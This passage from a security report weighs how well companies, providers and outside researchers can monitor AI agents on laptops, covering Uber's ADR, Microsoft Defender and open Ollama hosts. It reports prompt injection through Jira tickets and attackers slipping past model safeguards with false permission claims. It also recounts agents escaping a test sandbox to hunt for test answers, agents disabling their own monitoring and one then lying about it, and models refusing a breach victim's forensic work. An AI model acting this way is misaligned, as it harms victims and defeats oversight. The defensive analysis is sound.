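A single well-chosen test can prove that a limit exists. The twin experiment needed only a few cases because the two behavioural rules had no information that could separate the pairs, so more twins would have given the same result. The missed agent in the virtual machine also proves a limit. A few cases can also prove that something is possible. AgentLoupe's two attacks prove that a label can carry a prompt's identity through a file to a later process.

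The precision of the behavioural rules depends on how many twins the researchers chose to include. Without the three twins, both rules would have had a precision of about 0.90. With 30 instead of three, both would have fallen below 0.25. An employer could not use either figure to predict what share of its own alarms would be correct, because that share depends on how often its staff run programs that resemble agents.

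Agent Detector flagged none of the nine harmless workloads, but this is also weak evidence that its false-alarm rate is low. If a detector wrongly flags a share q of harmless workloads, it will pass nine in a row with probability (1 − q)⁹. That probability is still 5% when q is 28%, so nine clean results can't rule out a false-alarm rate of more than a quarter. Even at a rate of 1%, a company that scans 1,000 laptops eight times a day would show 80 unwarranted notices daily. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, researchers would need about 300 independent harmless workloads without a false alarm.

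Another limitation is that the synthetic agents followed a timetable and did no real work, while a real agent pauses when its user reads, thinks or goes to lunch. Canale and Soulis don't know how much of the time real agents hold a connection that the detector can identify, and the 37.5% applies only to the one pattern they tested. They propose running the detector silently on a pilot group of employees for a few weeks and reporting only totals. Larger deployments, such as Uber's ADR system for monitoring agents, are a better place to look for such rates than any test bench of this size.

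## What organisations find when they monitor agents on their own devices

Uber monitors the coding agents on its staff's MacBooks with a system called Agentic AI Detection and Response (ADR). *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes more than ten months of use, during which the system grew to cover over 7,200 computers and process over 10,000 agent sessions a day. Nearly all of the paper's authors worked at Uber, so this is a company's account of its own system, but it includes results that marketing material would probably omit.

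### Rebuilding sessions from the agents' own files

ADR's sensor is a small program that runs every hour on each laptop and takes about 0.18 seconds. It reads the files and databases where the agents Cursor, Claude Code and Cline (which works inside a code editor) store their history. It rebuilds each session from these scattered entries, linking the user's prompt to the model's reasoning, the tools it called and the results. It also lists the laptop's MCP servers and installed software packages, then sends everything to Uber's security systems, giving them much of the context that EDR lacks.

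Canale and Soulis's detector also ran hourly and missed agents that weren't active during a scan. ADR mostly avoids this problem because it reads stored history, so it can still collect a ten-minute session that happened between two runs. But a user or a hijacked agent has up to an hour to edit that history before ADR reads it.

The sensor depends on file formats that the agents' developers control. If an update to Cursor moved its database or renamed a field, Uber could lose sessions until its engineers adapted the sensor. A home-made agent may store no history. The sensor also misses anything that the files it reads don't record, so Uber would still need EDR to detect the altered helper module's upload in the invoice task.

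Li and colleagues considered using a gateway instead, a server that intercepts the agents' traffic to models and tools. They rejected it because it would require changes to the agents, would not work with streamed replies, and would miss information about the laptop. However, a gateway would keep its copy of the traffic where the user couldn't edit it.

Uber keeps the records for 13 months, whereas Anthropic normally keeps commercial customers' prompts for 30 days. Only security staff can open Uber's records, and software removes passwords and similar secrets where it can. Even so, Uber's staff give up some privacy for the added security, because the company keeps a long record of what they asked their agents to do.

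### Results on the benchmark

Having a language model analyse every session closely would be expensive, so ADR works in two stages. GPT-4o first screens each session and dismisses it only if it is clearly harmless. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 then examines the remaining sessions, and can inspect a tool's source code, look up known attack techniques and check company policy. People review the resulting alerts.

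Before deployment, another program searched for attacks that ADR might miss. It generated variations on known attacks, ran them in a sandbox, and scored them on how far they got, how harmless they looked and how much damage they could do. It then generated new variations on the highest-scoring attacks. The second stage can consult the results.

Li and colleagues tested ADR and three published detectors on ADR-Bench, a set of 302 tasks that they built from published attacks, earlier benchmarks and Uber's experience. The tasks average 28.5 tool calls, and 42 of the 302 are harmful.

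| Detector | Harmful tasks caught (of 42) | Harmless tasks flagged (of 260) | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR | 28 | 0 | $0.024 |
| ALRPHFS | 17 | 34 | $0.001 |
| GuardAgent | 9 | 30 | $0.012 |
| LlamaFirewall | 8 | 40 | $0.459 |

ADR had an advantage because the same team built the detector, the benchmark and the list of 17 attack techniques on which both are based. Its lead was smaller on AgentDojo, a public prompt injection benchmark built by other researchers. There, ADR caught all 38 attacks and ALRPHFS caught 32, and each flagged three of the 55 harmless tasks.

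On ADR-Bench, ADR did worst on attacks that abuse permissions, catching one of five. These may be hard to recognise because the agent has permission for each step it takes. The first stage also misclassified some attacks as harmless. When Li and colleagues removed it, ADR caught about 80% of attacks, up from 67%, with two false alarms, and the cost rose to $0.031 per task.

If Uber's real sessions cost as much as the benchmark tasks, the first stage would save about $70 a day on 10,000 sessions, which is little for a company its size. Preventing false alarms probably matters more. Two false alarms in 260 harmless tasks is a rate of about 0.8%, or roughly 77 a day at Uber's volume, and a person would have to review each one.

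### Why about half the alerts at Uber were false

In production, Uber's analysts judged 49% of ADR's alerts to be false positives. Another 34% were true positives, and 17% were true but not malicious, mostly set off by Uber's own security testers. The 49% figure is not directly comparable to the benchmark's zero false alarms because the two measure different things.

The benchmark figure is the share of harmless tasks that ADR flagged, while the production figure is the share of alerts that were wrong. If ADR raised 20 alerts a day at Uber and about ten were false, its false-alarm rate would be 0.1% of about 10,000 daily sessions. At that rate, a test with 260 harmless tasks would produce no false alarms 77% of the time, so the same detector could easily have produced both results. Li and colleagues don't report how many alerts ADR raised, so nobody outside Uber can calculate its actual false-alarm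 rate. The benchmark alone can't rule out a rate of 1%, or about 100 false alarms a day.

The sessions at Uber also differed from those in the benchmark. About 14% of the benchmark tasks were harmful, spread across all 17 techniques. At Uber, leaked credentials were fairly common and other kinds of attack were "exceedingly rare". Many of the false alerts came from long sessions in which an agent analysed a large codebase. The benchmark's harmless tasks, some of them written by GPT-4, may have been easier to judge. Li and colleagues add that many of the alerts labelled false were cautious referrals of complicated sessions, which analysts then cleared.

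An alert with about an even chance of being wrong is still useful. Uber's analysts found something real in about half of the alerts they opened, counting the security tests, compared with about one in 101 in the earlier base-rate example.

The number of attacks ADR missed in production is unknown, because analysts labelled only the sessions it flagged. The benchmark suggests it misses about a third, but this estimate is imprecise because it is based on only 42 attacks, with a 95% interval of roughly 21% to 48%. Attackers may also use different methods from those in the benchmark.

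Uber staged both of the multi-step attacks that Li and colleagues describe in detail. In one, an internal exercise, the attacker added a shell tool to an assistant and told it to download and run code, supposedly to test a sandbox. In the other, the team recreated a published attack in which an email creates a ticket with hidden instructions in Jira, a program for tracking tasks. When a developer's agent opens the ticket, the instructions make it read local configuration files and send out credentials. ADR detected both attacks. The deployment is therefore good evidence that monitoring can find careless leaks, but weak evidence about real attackers, who may have been absent or gone unnoticed.

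Uber could estimate how many attacks ADR misses by reviewing a random sample of the sessions it did not flag. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in 10,000 of these sessions was harmful, reviewers would need to check about 30,000 of them and find no harmful ones. That is three days of Uber's traffic, and the reviewers would have to recognise every attack they read. Planting more staged attacks would take less work, but would only measure how well ADR catches the kinds of attack that testers think of.

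### Checking prompts before they leave the laptop

ADR's most useful finding was that staff were accidentally leaking credentials, such as passwords and access keys. It found hundreds of serious cases, across 26 categories, in which credentials had left Uber's network. Uber's security team had these credentials replaced, but there were soon too many alerts to review by hand. Credentials had often left the company before an alert appeared. This is hard to avoid with a sensor that runs hourly, because ADR collects the session half an hour after a leak on average.

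Uber therefore added a check that runs before the agent receives a prompt. The check uses hooks, the same kind of script that Cursor offers for logging. Cursor and Claude Code both introduced hooks in late 2025. Uber's script searches the prompt for text that matches a known key format or looks too random to be ordinary writing. If it finds a likely credential, it can block the prompt.

Across hundreds of thousands of sessions, the check correctly identified 206 credentials and wrongly flagged six other strings, a precision of 97.2%. This simple method suits blocking better than ADR's two-stage detector, which took an average of 18.5 seconds per benchmark task, a long wait before each prompt. Half of the detector's alerts are also wrong, so blocking on them would keep interrupting people's work.

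The 97.2% does not measure how many credentials the check missed. A search for key formats and random-looking text could miss a password made of ordinary words. Checking only the user's prompt also would not stop an agent from later reading a key in a file and sending it to the model. Li and colleagues found that such simple rules work for fixed patterns but fail on attacks that can be judged only by understanding what a tool does or what the user wanted.

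### Microsoft's tools for finding local agents

Most companies are more likely to buy monitoring than to build it. In June 2026, Microsoft wrote that most security teams could not see what local agents were doing, though this was partly a sales argument, because it was launching a product to solve the problem. Microsoft had begun in May with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, according to its *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026). Digital Matters' *Defender AI Agent Discovery* (2026) reports that Microsoft's security software, Defender, could identify more than 20 types of local agent in June and more than 60 by November.

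Defender recognises supported agents by their activity on Windows and macOS. Microsoft's *Now generally available* (2026) explains that the resulting inventory links each agent to a device and a user account, and lists its version, its process and when Defender found it. It can also include the MCP servers the agent is set up to use and the commands that start them. An administrator could learn that an employee's Claude Code can reach the customer database, but not whether the employee has ever asked it to. The list of supported agents includes Ollama's desktop app, but not home-made scripts like those in Canale and Soulis's tests.

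Microsoft says that, for supported agents on Windows, Defender can also check the content of a session when the user submits a prompt, before the agent uses a tool, and after the tool returns a result. If a web page contains a prompt injection, for example, Defender can detect it in the tool's result and stop the agent before it acts. Customers can choose to block such actions or only record them. Microsoft recommends recording first to see how accurate the alerts are, so each customer has to work out its own false-alarm rate.

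These checks also rely on hooks, so Defender can make them only where the agent's developer has provided the right ones. For some other agents, Defender inspects the traffic between the agent and the model. Appel notes in *Configure AI agent runtime protection preview with Microsoft Defender for Endpoint* that this works only for listed agents, and fails if the agent uses HTTP/3 (a newer web protocol) or certificate pinning (rejecting any encrypted connection that doesn't present the expected certificate). In June, Miller (2026) judged in *Find and Secure Local AI Tools with Defender for Endpoint* that Defender helped protect "a narrow but important range" of agents. The list of agents has grown since then.

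Microsoft describes the content checks as quick inspections at fixed points rather than continuous monitoring of the agent's process, so they would also miss the helper module's upload.

### Blocking agents and limiting what they can do

Microsoft's *A guide to governing local AI agents with Intune* (2026) describes how employers can find agents on Windows devices and restrict them using Intune, Microsoft's device management service. Agent 365, Microsoft's system for tracking agents, identifies them by combining information from Defender, Intune and Microsoft's sign-in service. An administrator can then use Intune to ban an app. Intune marks any laptop with the app installed as non-compliant, and the sign-in service can refuse that laptop access to company resources until the employee uninstalls the app.

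This control, still in preview, covers fewer agents than Defender can find. It identifies programs from Intune's app inventory, which contains only conventionally installed Windows programs and Microsoft Store apps. Administrators can't select editor extensions, standalone programs or packages from npm, which developers use to install many command-line tools. Defender can find Cline, for example, but Cline is an editor extension, so administrators can't ban it this way without banning the whole editor.

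KBY Technologies' *Intune Software Compliance Policy for AI Agents* concludes that the policy suits desktop AI apps well and command-line tools poorly. It also notes that Intune collects no app inventory until an administrator sets up a policy for it. The compliance policy's block applies to the whole device even when the agent isn't running, so someone who installed an AI app out of curiosity could lose access to email and files.

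Microsoft also offers a set of restrictions aimed at OpenClaw. They limit software that such agents commonly need, including Node.js (which runs JavaScript) and the Linux system inside Windows. Microsoft's *Local AI Agent Baseline* warns that these restrictions may not prevent every way of running an agent and may block other programs. Developers who use Node.js for ordinary work would be most likely to notice the restrictions.

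For agents that an employer wants to allow, Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) can limit the damage from an undetected attack. The agent's developer uses MXC to run each task inside a container, and Windows limits the files and network connections the task can use. The employer uses Intune to set the maximum access any container may have, such as write access to a project folder but no access to a folder of credentials. If an agent requests more, Windows denies the request and returns enough information for the agent to adjust it.

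If the invoice script ran in a container with no outside network access, the altered module could not upload the invoices, even if nobody had noticed the change. But MXC protects only agents whose developers have adopted it. Microsoft made MXC generally available on Windows 11 in November 2026, and the Intune policy initially covers GitHub Copilot CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI. Little is known yet about how these controls work in practice. *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (Burgerhout, 2026), a specialist's review of that month's Intune announcements, found that almost everything was still in preview.

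### How many agents there are

Microsoft (2026) reports that organisations have registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365 since its launch in May. This is Microsoft's own count and covers both local and cloud agents, so it doesn't show how many run on laptops. It may also include agents that nobody uses.

Counts from Defender need similar care in interpretation. Microsoft defines one agent as a combination of a user, a device and a type of agent. A developer who uses Claude Code in 15 project folders on one laptop adds one agent to the count, while a developer who has both Claude Code and Codex CLI on each of two computers adds four. A company that reports 4,000 agents might have 4,000 people using them or only 1,000.

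Uber's figures come closer to measuring actual use because they count sessions that the sensor found on computers. Dividing 10,000 daily sessions by 7,200 computers gives about 1.4 sessions per computer per day. The average for computers in use was probably higher, since 7,200 is the total ADR had reached and some would have been idle on any given day. The figures come from Uber's own system, which covers only three agents, so they leave out any others its staff may have used.

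Li and colleagues cite more than 16,800 public MCP servers listed in 2025 on MCP.so, an online directory. That count doesn't show how many companies have installed them. The researchers' own benchmark contains 133 servers, about 19% of them malicious. They chose that mix for the test, so it doesn't indicate what share of the servers on real laptops is malicious.

### Small firms and personal devices

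Small firms may not be able to use the same tools. Defender's agent inventory requires Defender for Endpoint Plan 2, which comes with Microsoft's larger enterprise packages. Digital Matters found no confirmation that the inventory works with Business Premium, the package for smaller companies, and advises those companies to assume it doesn't, though they can buy Plan 2 as part of an add-on. Small firms are also unlikely to have Uber's capacity to build a sensor and review its alerts, so Uber's results may not apply where nobody has time for that review.

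Larger companies also have monitoring gaps. As of June, according to Microsoft, agent discovery worked only if Defender was the active antivirus program, which may exclude companies that use another vendor's product. Discovery also did not work in the separate clouds that Microsoft runs for some governments.

None of this covers an employee's own laptop unless the employer manages it. On personal phones, Intune can stop a supported AI app from copying work text into other apps or saving work files to personal storage, even if the employer doesn't manage the phone. But the app's developer has to build in support for this, and the restrictions don't give the employer a record of what an agent did.

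An employer can also block personal laptops from company systems, but an employee might still paste a document into a personal email and open it at home. If strict rules on company laptops led more people to do this, the employer's records would show fewer unapproved agents even though staff were using just as many.

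## What internet scans, recovered logs and incident reports show

Uber could put a sensor on 7,200 laptops because it managed them. Outsiders can't do this on other people's machines. They learn about agents there mostly from accidents, such as a server left open to the internet, logs that a criminal forgot to protect, or an attack that a victim happened to notice, and each kind of evidence leaves out different people.

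| Evidence | Who finds it | What it can contain | Who is missing from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet scan | Outside researchers | The models that an open server offers | People who keep the default settings |
| Recovered logs | Outside researchers | Prompts, tools, target lists and stolen data | Attackers who expose nothing |
| Provider's records | The provider | Prompts and outputs, compared across accounts | People who run their own models |
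| Victim's records | The organisation under attack | The attacker's actions on its systems | Attackers it doesn't notice |

### A scan of open Ollama servers

*Silent Brothers*, published by SentinelLABS in January 2026, counts the machines on which strangers can reach the local runtime Ollama. SentinelLABS is part of the security company SentinelOne and did the work with Censys, which maps the internet.

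A scanner sends short requests to internet addresses and records which ones answer the way Ollama does. A server that answers also lists its models, their size and format, and what they can do. Over 293 days, the scan made 7.23 million observations of 175,108 machines running Ollama in 130 countries.

The figure of 175,108 hosts is a running total. The scan averaged about 24,700 observations a day, so it found at most that many hosts on an average day. It found 36% of the hosts only once. Another 13%, or about 23,000, appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for nearly 76% of all observations. An observation means only that a host answered the scanner. A host could answer 200 times without its owner ever sending it a prompt, so SentinelLABS's description of this persistent core as generating most of the activity may not reflect actual use. If the scan counted hosts by internet address,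 as such scans commonly do, a home computer that gets a new address every week would appear as dozens of short-lived hosts.

About 48% of the hosts advertised tool calling, a label that describes the model. The scan can't show whether a host also has a program that carries out the model's requests, so the 48% is better read as the share of hosts that could supply the model for somebody's agent. SentinelLABS goes further and takes the label as a sign that the hosts can execute code and contact other systems.

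Many of the hosts were not personal devices. By one classification, 56% were on fixed telecom networks, which include home internet providers. By another, only 32% were on telecom or residential networks, and 32% were at the largest cloud companies. SentinelLABS could not classify between 16% and 19% of the hosts. A cloud company can stop abuse by shutting down a rented server, but nobody has similar control over a computer in someone's home. Chan and colleagues' idea of asking cloud companies to check on their customers would therefore reach only some of these machines.

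The scan shows even less about private hosts. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from programs on the same machine, and the owner has to change a setting before anyone else can reach it. The total number of hosts is about 1.75 million if one user in ten has changed the setting, or 17.5 million if one in a hundred has, and the scan gives no reason to prefer either figure. The exposed hosts are probably unrepresentative too, since people who share a server have more reason to change the setting than people who use a model on their own laptop. The 200 laptops in the reminder fraud would not appear in the count, because the fraudsters would gain nothing by opening them to strangers.

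The scan doesn't cover what people asked the exposed models, but it gives one hint about how people use them. At least 201 hosts, about 0.1% of the total, had a standard set of instructions telling the model to drop its safety limits. The true number may be higher, because SentinelLABS could read only the instructions that hosts revealed. Some people want an unrestricted model for harmless reasons, so the instructions alone don't show misuse.

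Exposure also undoes much of the privacy that leads people to run a model locally. A stranger can send prompts to an open host and, if the owner has connected it to documents, ask about those too. SentinelLABS found combinations of models that suggest some owners have connected documents. It also warns that criminals could generate spam for free on other people's hosts, so that their prompts would reach neither a provider nor a machine they own. SentinelLABS presents this as a risk and doesn't count any cases.

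### Logs that attackers left exposed

Claude Code saves every conversation to a text file on the user's machine, including when the user is a criminal. Cisco's threat research group, Talos, collected such files from machines running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, and published its findings in August 2026. The attackers had put the files online by mistake, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

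Talos calls its collection significant but doesn't say how many logs or people it includes. It describes nine operations, plus several workspaces that belonged to people hunting for software flaws. The amount of evidence varies widely. Talos recovered 64 sessions from one operation and only two from another, though the agent took more than 4,200 actions in those two. For a third, Talos recovered no conversations and worked from instruction files, tools and output.

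In most cases the models' safety training gave little protection. Attackers often got help by claiming, without proof, that they had permission. Some split a job into pieces that each looked harmless, exploiting the weakness that *Magnet* identified in session-by-session checks. Models sometimes refused, but not always soon enough. One person with little understanding of programming wanted software to flood websites with traffic, and had a basic working version before the model began to object. Skilled attackers gained much more from AI than novices, who struggled to improve or repair what they had built.

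The recovered files contain evidence that a provider would find hard to get. In the case without a conversation, the operator had a list of 9,180 target machines and a folder of data apparently taken from 54 of them. The provider may well have received the operator's written instructions, since coding agents commonly send such files to the model, but it would not have received the whole folder.

In another case, the operator had taken over other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. The logs recorded payments and up to 582 machines connected at once. The recovered conversations show an AI agent maintaining the operator's servers but don't connect it to the mining software, so whether to count this as an "AI-enabled" crime is a judgment call.

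Talos could also check what attackers had told the model. The owner of a bulk-mail system planned to send millions of people a notice about their accounts on a social site. The model first objected that many of them had never joined the site. The owner replied that the addresses came from the site's former users, and the model withdrew its objection. Talos compared this claim with forum posts from 2009 to 2011 in which people complained that the same site had taken their address books and contacted their friends. A provider could make the same comparison, but not with a classifier that has access only to the conversation.

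This evidence doesn't prove that local execution hid the attackers from providers, because most of the agents used hosted models and the providers had received most of the same conversations. Talos doesn't report whether the providers had flagged or suspended any of the accounts, so its evidence provides very little information about how often providers catch misuse afterwards, though it provides a good deal about how often models refuse.

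Even a full transcript did not always settle whether there had been misuse. One Brazilian Portuguese-speaking user kept test spreadsheets and had a report from a security company, as a legitimate tester would, but also tested passwords on a server after acknowledging that it was not part of the target. Talos's Nick Biasini told Axios that models are "in a tough spot" because they also have to help people who look for vulnerabilities for a living. A provider with perfect records would have the same difficulty unless it could check whether the target's owner had agreed to the test.

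### An operator with records on both sides

Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a rare case in which a provider's records can be compared with the attacker's own. The attacker, who spoke Chinese, directed an AI agent through the messaging app Telegram. When told to start a file server, the agent started it in the attacker's home directory, which exposed everything there, including access keys, target lists, command history and session logs.

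Unit 42 established from these files that the operator had tried to attack more than 460 targets. In the recovered session of May 7, 2026, the agent chose vulnerabilities and searched for targets without further instructions, but failed to break into any of them. Working by hand, the operator took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 systems. Unit 42 could not count the victims of another batch of attacks because the operator had deleted the list.

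The operator had also used Codex, or at least set it up in folders used for developing attacks. Unit 42 found no Codex conversations on the machine because the operator had configured the program to limit the storage of responses. That setting does not affect the records OpenAI keeps for safety purposes. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules, and that it had disabled an account it believed was part of the campaign because of repeated attempts. It disabled the account before Unit 42 shared its findings.

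OpenAI had evidence that was missing from the operator's machine, and Unit 42 had evidence of manual attacks that no model provider would have received. Disabling the account did not end the campaign, because the operator relied mainly on another company's model.

CloudSEK, another security company, reconstructed a similar operation, also from an open file server that exposed the operator's home directory. That operator also gave instructions to agents over Telegram. Such mistakes may become more common as attackers let agents manage their machines, but an attacker who reads these reports can easily tell an agent to keep its files in a separate folder.

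### Google's threat reports

Google learns about attackers through the Gemini models it provides and the incidents its Mandiant unit investigates. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) lists both as sources, along with the group's own research. The September edition drew on a similar mix, according to CyberInsider.

Google's reports may therefore rely less on reading Gemini traffic than readers assume. The evidence for the main case in the November edition from Google Threat Intelligence Group came instead from an exposed server that attackers used to prepare their operations (Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*). The server contained a system of several agents connected to both frontier and local models. When a software company released a security fix, the agents compared the old and new code to find the flaw,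 wrote an attack and launched it against machines that had not yet installed the fix.

Google concluded that this was the first cyberattack automated from start to finish with no person involved. It also found stolen data on the server. A settings file described the system as a pilot. Otto (2026) notes in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the attribution to Russian speakers rests on comments in the code, and that Google did not name a group or a state.

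If the attackers had a local model write the attacks, the frontier models' providers may have received only requests that looked like ordinary security research. The news reports don't describe how the attackers divided the work between the models, so it isn't clear how much the providers could have noticed.

Attackers' targets have a better chance of noticing an attack, at least for now. Google found that agent frameworks "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces in network traffic and code that make them easier to catch. These traces appear on the victim's systems no matter where the model runs. They raise s in the earlier formula, H × c × (1 − s), where s is the chance that someone other than the provider catches a harmful session. Google expects the frameworks to become stealthier, which would lower s again.

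A provider's records are also less useful when attacks happen quickly. In the September edition, Google described a criminal who used several agents to build and launch a large password-stealing operation in less than six hours. A provider that reviewed the account the next morning would be too late to stop that attack, but could still help investigators and prevent the next one.

SecurityBrief reports that Google disrupted several of the campaigns in the September edition by disabling accounts and other assets. But attackers may use someone else's account. In one case, an attacker used an exposed access token to enter a company's cloud system and turn on AI services there. Talos also found signs that some attackers were using compromised company accounts. Such misuse would appear to the provider to come from an established business customer, and suspending the account would also cut off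 the victim.

Investigators working from recovered logs cannot compare accounts the way a provider can. Talos and Unit 42 had only what each operator had exposed, so they could not tell whether other people were doing the same thing from other machines.

### Evidence on attackers' choice of models

If attackers were switching from hosted models to ones they run themselves, providers' reports would cover a shrinking share of the misuse. Several cases suggest such a shift. The system on the server Google found used both local and hosted models. One person in Talos's report, a Spanish speaker looking for flaws in apps that run inside Telegram, spent a long time trying to persuade a model that kept refusing, then switched to one without such limits, which did the work quickly. The attacker who turned on AI services in a company's cloud system also requested more graphics hardware there, which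 running a large open-weight model would require.

But an operator who leaves a strict provider may simply move to another one. The operator Unit 42 described used the hosted service of DeepSeek, a Chinese company, even though anyone can download its models, so DeepSeek received the agent's prompts. Unit 42 thinks the operator picked DeepSeek because its safety controls were weak, and that controls at Western companies probably made their models less useful for these attacks. Talos doesn't say where the Spanish speaker's second model ran, so it may also have been on somebody else's server.

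Attackers also have practical reasons to stay with hosted models. A stolen company account gives them a stronger model than a laptop can run, and they don't have to buy any hardware.

Axios reports that the attackers in Talos's collection used mostly closed models. This is limited evidence about attackers in general, because Talos studied logs from Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, which normally call hosted models. Someone who ran an open-weight model through a home-made script might have left no such log. These logs would therefore show mostly closed models even if half of all attackers had stopped using them.

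In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026), who writes a newsletter about open models, looks at the amount of harm. He had argued a few weeks earlier that releasing the weights of Anthropic's Mythos in April would have been more or less fine. His evidence was that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model he considered similarly capable, had been available for more than a month, and he could find little public sign that much had changed.

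Then, in October 2026, a wave of critical software flaws was disclosed, which some people called "Black October". Lambert still largely stood by his argument, but he was nervous and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. He expected the software industry to go through an expensive period of adjustment. He also pointed out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. Someone who used the Firefox attack that Epoch AI built with GLM 5.3 would still have to get victims to visit a particular website.

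The lack of public evidence against GLM 5.3 supports Lambert's argument only if misuse of the model would have become public. No outside party sees the prompts people run on their own hardware, and a victim usually can't tell which model wrote an attack, so a modest amount of misuse would be hard to tell from none. A very large amount would probably show up in the total number of attacks, so the lack of evidence does count against the most alarming predictions.

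According to Otto, Google counted 22 previously unknown flaws under attack in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. The count doesn't record whether the attackers used a hosted model, a local one or none.

The cases show that some attackers use self-hosted models, often together with hosted ones, but not that the share of attackers doing so is growing. To measure that, researchers would need comparable samples from two dates, which a collection of attackers' mistakes is unlikely to provide.

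### Hugging Face's investigation

Defenders also have reasons to run their own models. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for developers. The agents escaped the test environment and searched Hugging Face's production database for the answers to the test, according to InfoQ (2026). On the way, they took over another company's system for running code and used it as a base. OpenAI said a combination of its models was responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not yet released (Fortune, 2026).

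Hugging Face found the intrusion with its own records. SC Media reports that the company used a language model to sort its security alerts, and that this system detected the attack. Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday, July 16, that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". InfoQ dates the attackers' actions from July 9 to July 13, so the agents had probably been active for about four days before the company detected them. Detection was fast compared with the other incidents in this section, but the agents still had time to reach several internal datasets and credentials.

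The investigators then analyzed about 17,600 actions, grouped into some 6,280 clusters. They first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which, Fortune reports, "refused a large part of that work" because of their safety rules. The material consisted of attack commands and malicious code, so a request to explain it looked much like a request from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines.

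Anthropic's safeguards obstructed a victim here, while Talos found attackers getting past several companies' safeguards with simple false claims. The models, versions and requests differed, so the two findings aren't directly comparable, but the same limitation could explain both. A model that can't check who is asking has to rely on the material and explanation it receives, so it can refuse an honest investigator who brings alarming material and help an attacker who makes up a reassuring explanation.

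Hugging Face advised other companies to choose a capable model that they can run themselves, and to have it ready before an incident. Running their own model avoids refusals and keeps the attacker's data and any stolen credentials inside the company. Hugging Face makes money from open models, so it has an interest in giving this advice. The reasoning still holds, because an investigator who sends a stolen password to a hosted model discloses it to another company.

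### Incidents involving providers' own agents

Having records doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on them in time. Information Age (2026) reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* that an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. The Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

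The gap between June and September includes both the time OpenAI took to notice and the time it then took to tell the government. Only the first reflects on its monitoring, and the dates alone don't show how long it was. A company that detected a breach within an hour and waited three months to report it would have the same gap as one that noticed late and reported at once.

In July, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip ended up as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) and a report in The Business Times covered the response of the police, who called the two months Anthropic took to detect and report the tip "unacceptable".

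Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic considered the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

These incidents happened while Anthropic was testing or using its own model. It should have better records in that setting than it would get from a customer's laptop, because it controls the model and can also control the agent loop and the tools. If it still takes two months to find and report a false statement to the police, then the provider's chance of catching a harmful session, c in the earlier formula, may be well below what full access to the records would allow. One possible reason is the base-rate problem,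 since a single web form among a very large number of test actions is hard to find unless someone thinks to search for it.

By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). This number can't be used to compare hosted agents with local ones, because a company that searches its records carefully will find more cases than one that doesn't, and nobody compiles a similar list for agents running on open-weight models in people's homes.

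Central records can also become unreliable. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) covers two cases OpenAI described on October 20. In both, an agent treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested the cause might be harmless over-persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

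OpenAI's agents evidently had enough access to interfere with monitoring on the company's side, much as an agent on a laptop can delete its session file. Moving a log to a server protects it from the agent only if the agent can't change the log or the software that writes it. The false denial is also a reason not to rely on an agent's account of its actions, wherever it runs.

Anthropic could investigate the false tip two months later because the model had been running under its control. If an open-weight model on someone's laptop had sent the same tip, the police would have had a spam message, and nobody else would have had a reason to look for the model that wrote it.

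## Privacy gains and disputes over telemetry

If a patient asks a model about an embarrassing symptom and the prompt stays on the patient's laptop, no company has a copy that criminals could steal, employees could read, engineers could train on or a court could demand. The same lack of a record would stop the police from tracing a false tip.

### What a user gains

A provider's servers hold conversations from millions of people, so one break-in can expose many conversations at once. If the conversations were stored on users' laptops instead, an attacker would have to break into each laptop to get them. But storing conversations locally doesn't make any single laptop safer. Malware running as the user could read Claude Code's plain-text history, for instance. Someone who has a badly maintained laptop and is being personally targeted might be safer leaving their conversations with a provider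 that has a security team.

Running the model locally also prevents the provider's employees and contractors from reading the conversation. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action over such access, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. They allege that reviewers at outside companies read millions of conversations without users' consent, and that OpenAI therefore misled them about privacy. Users have no easy way to check who opens their conversations on a company's servers.

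When a model runs locally, the company can't train on the user's text because it never receives it. OpenAI already doesn't train on business customers' data by default, and consumers can opt out. With a local model, business customers and consumers who opt out no longer have to rely on the company's promise. Consumers who never look at the setting gain more, because their text could otherwise be used for training.

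Legal demands are harder to judge from a provider's policies, because a court can override them.

### Chat logs in The New York Times v. OpenAI

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023. Most ChatGPT users had nothing to do with the dispute, but OpenAI held their conversations, and the newspaper wanted them as evidence.

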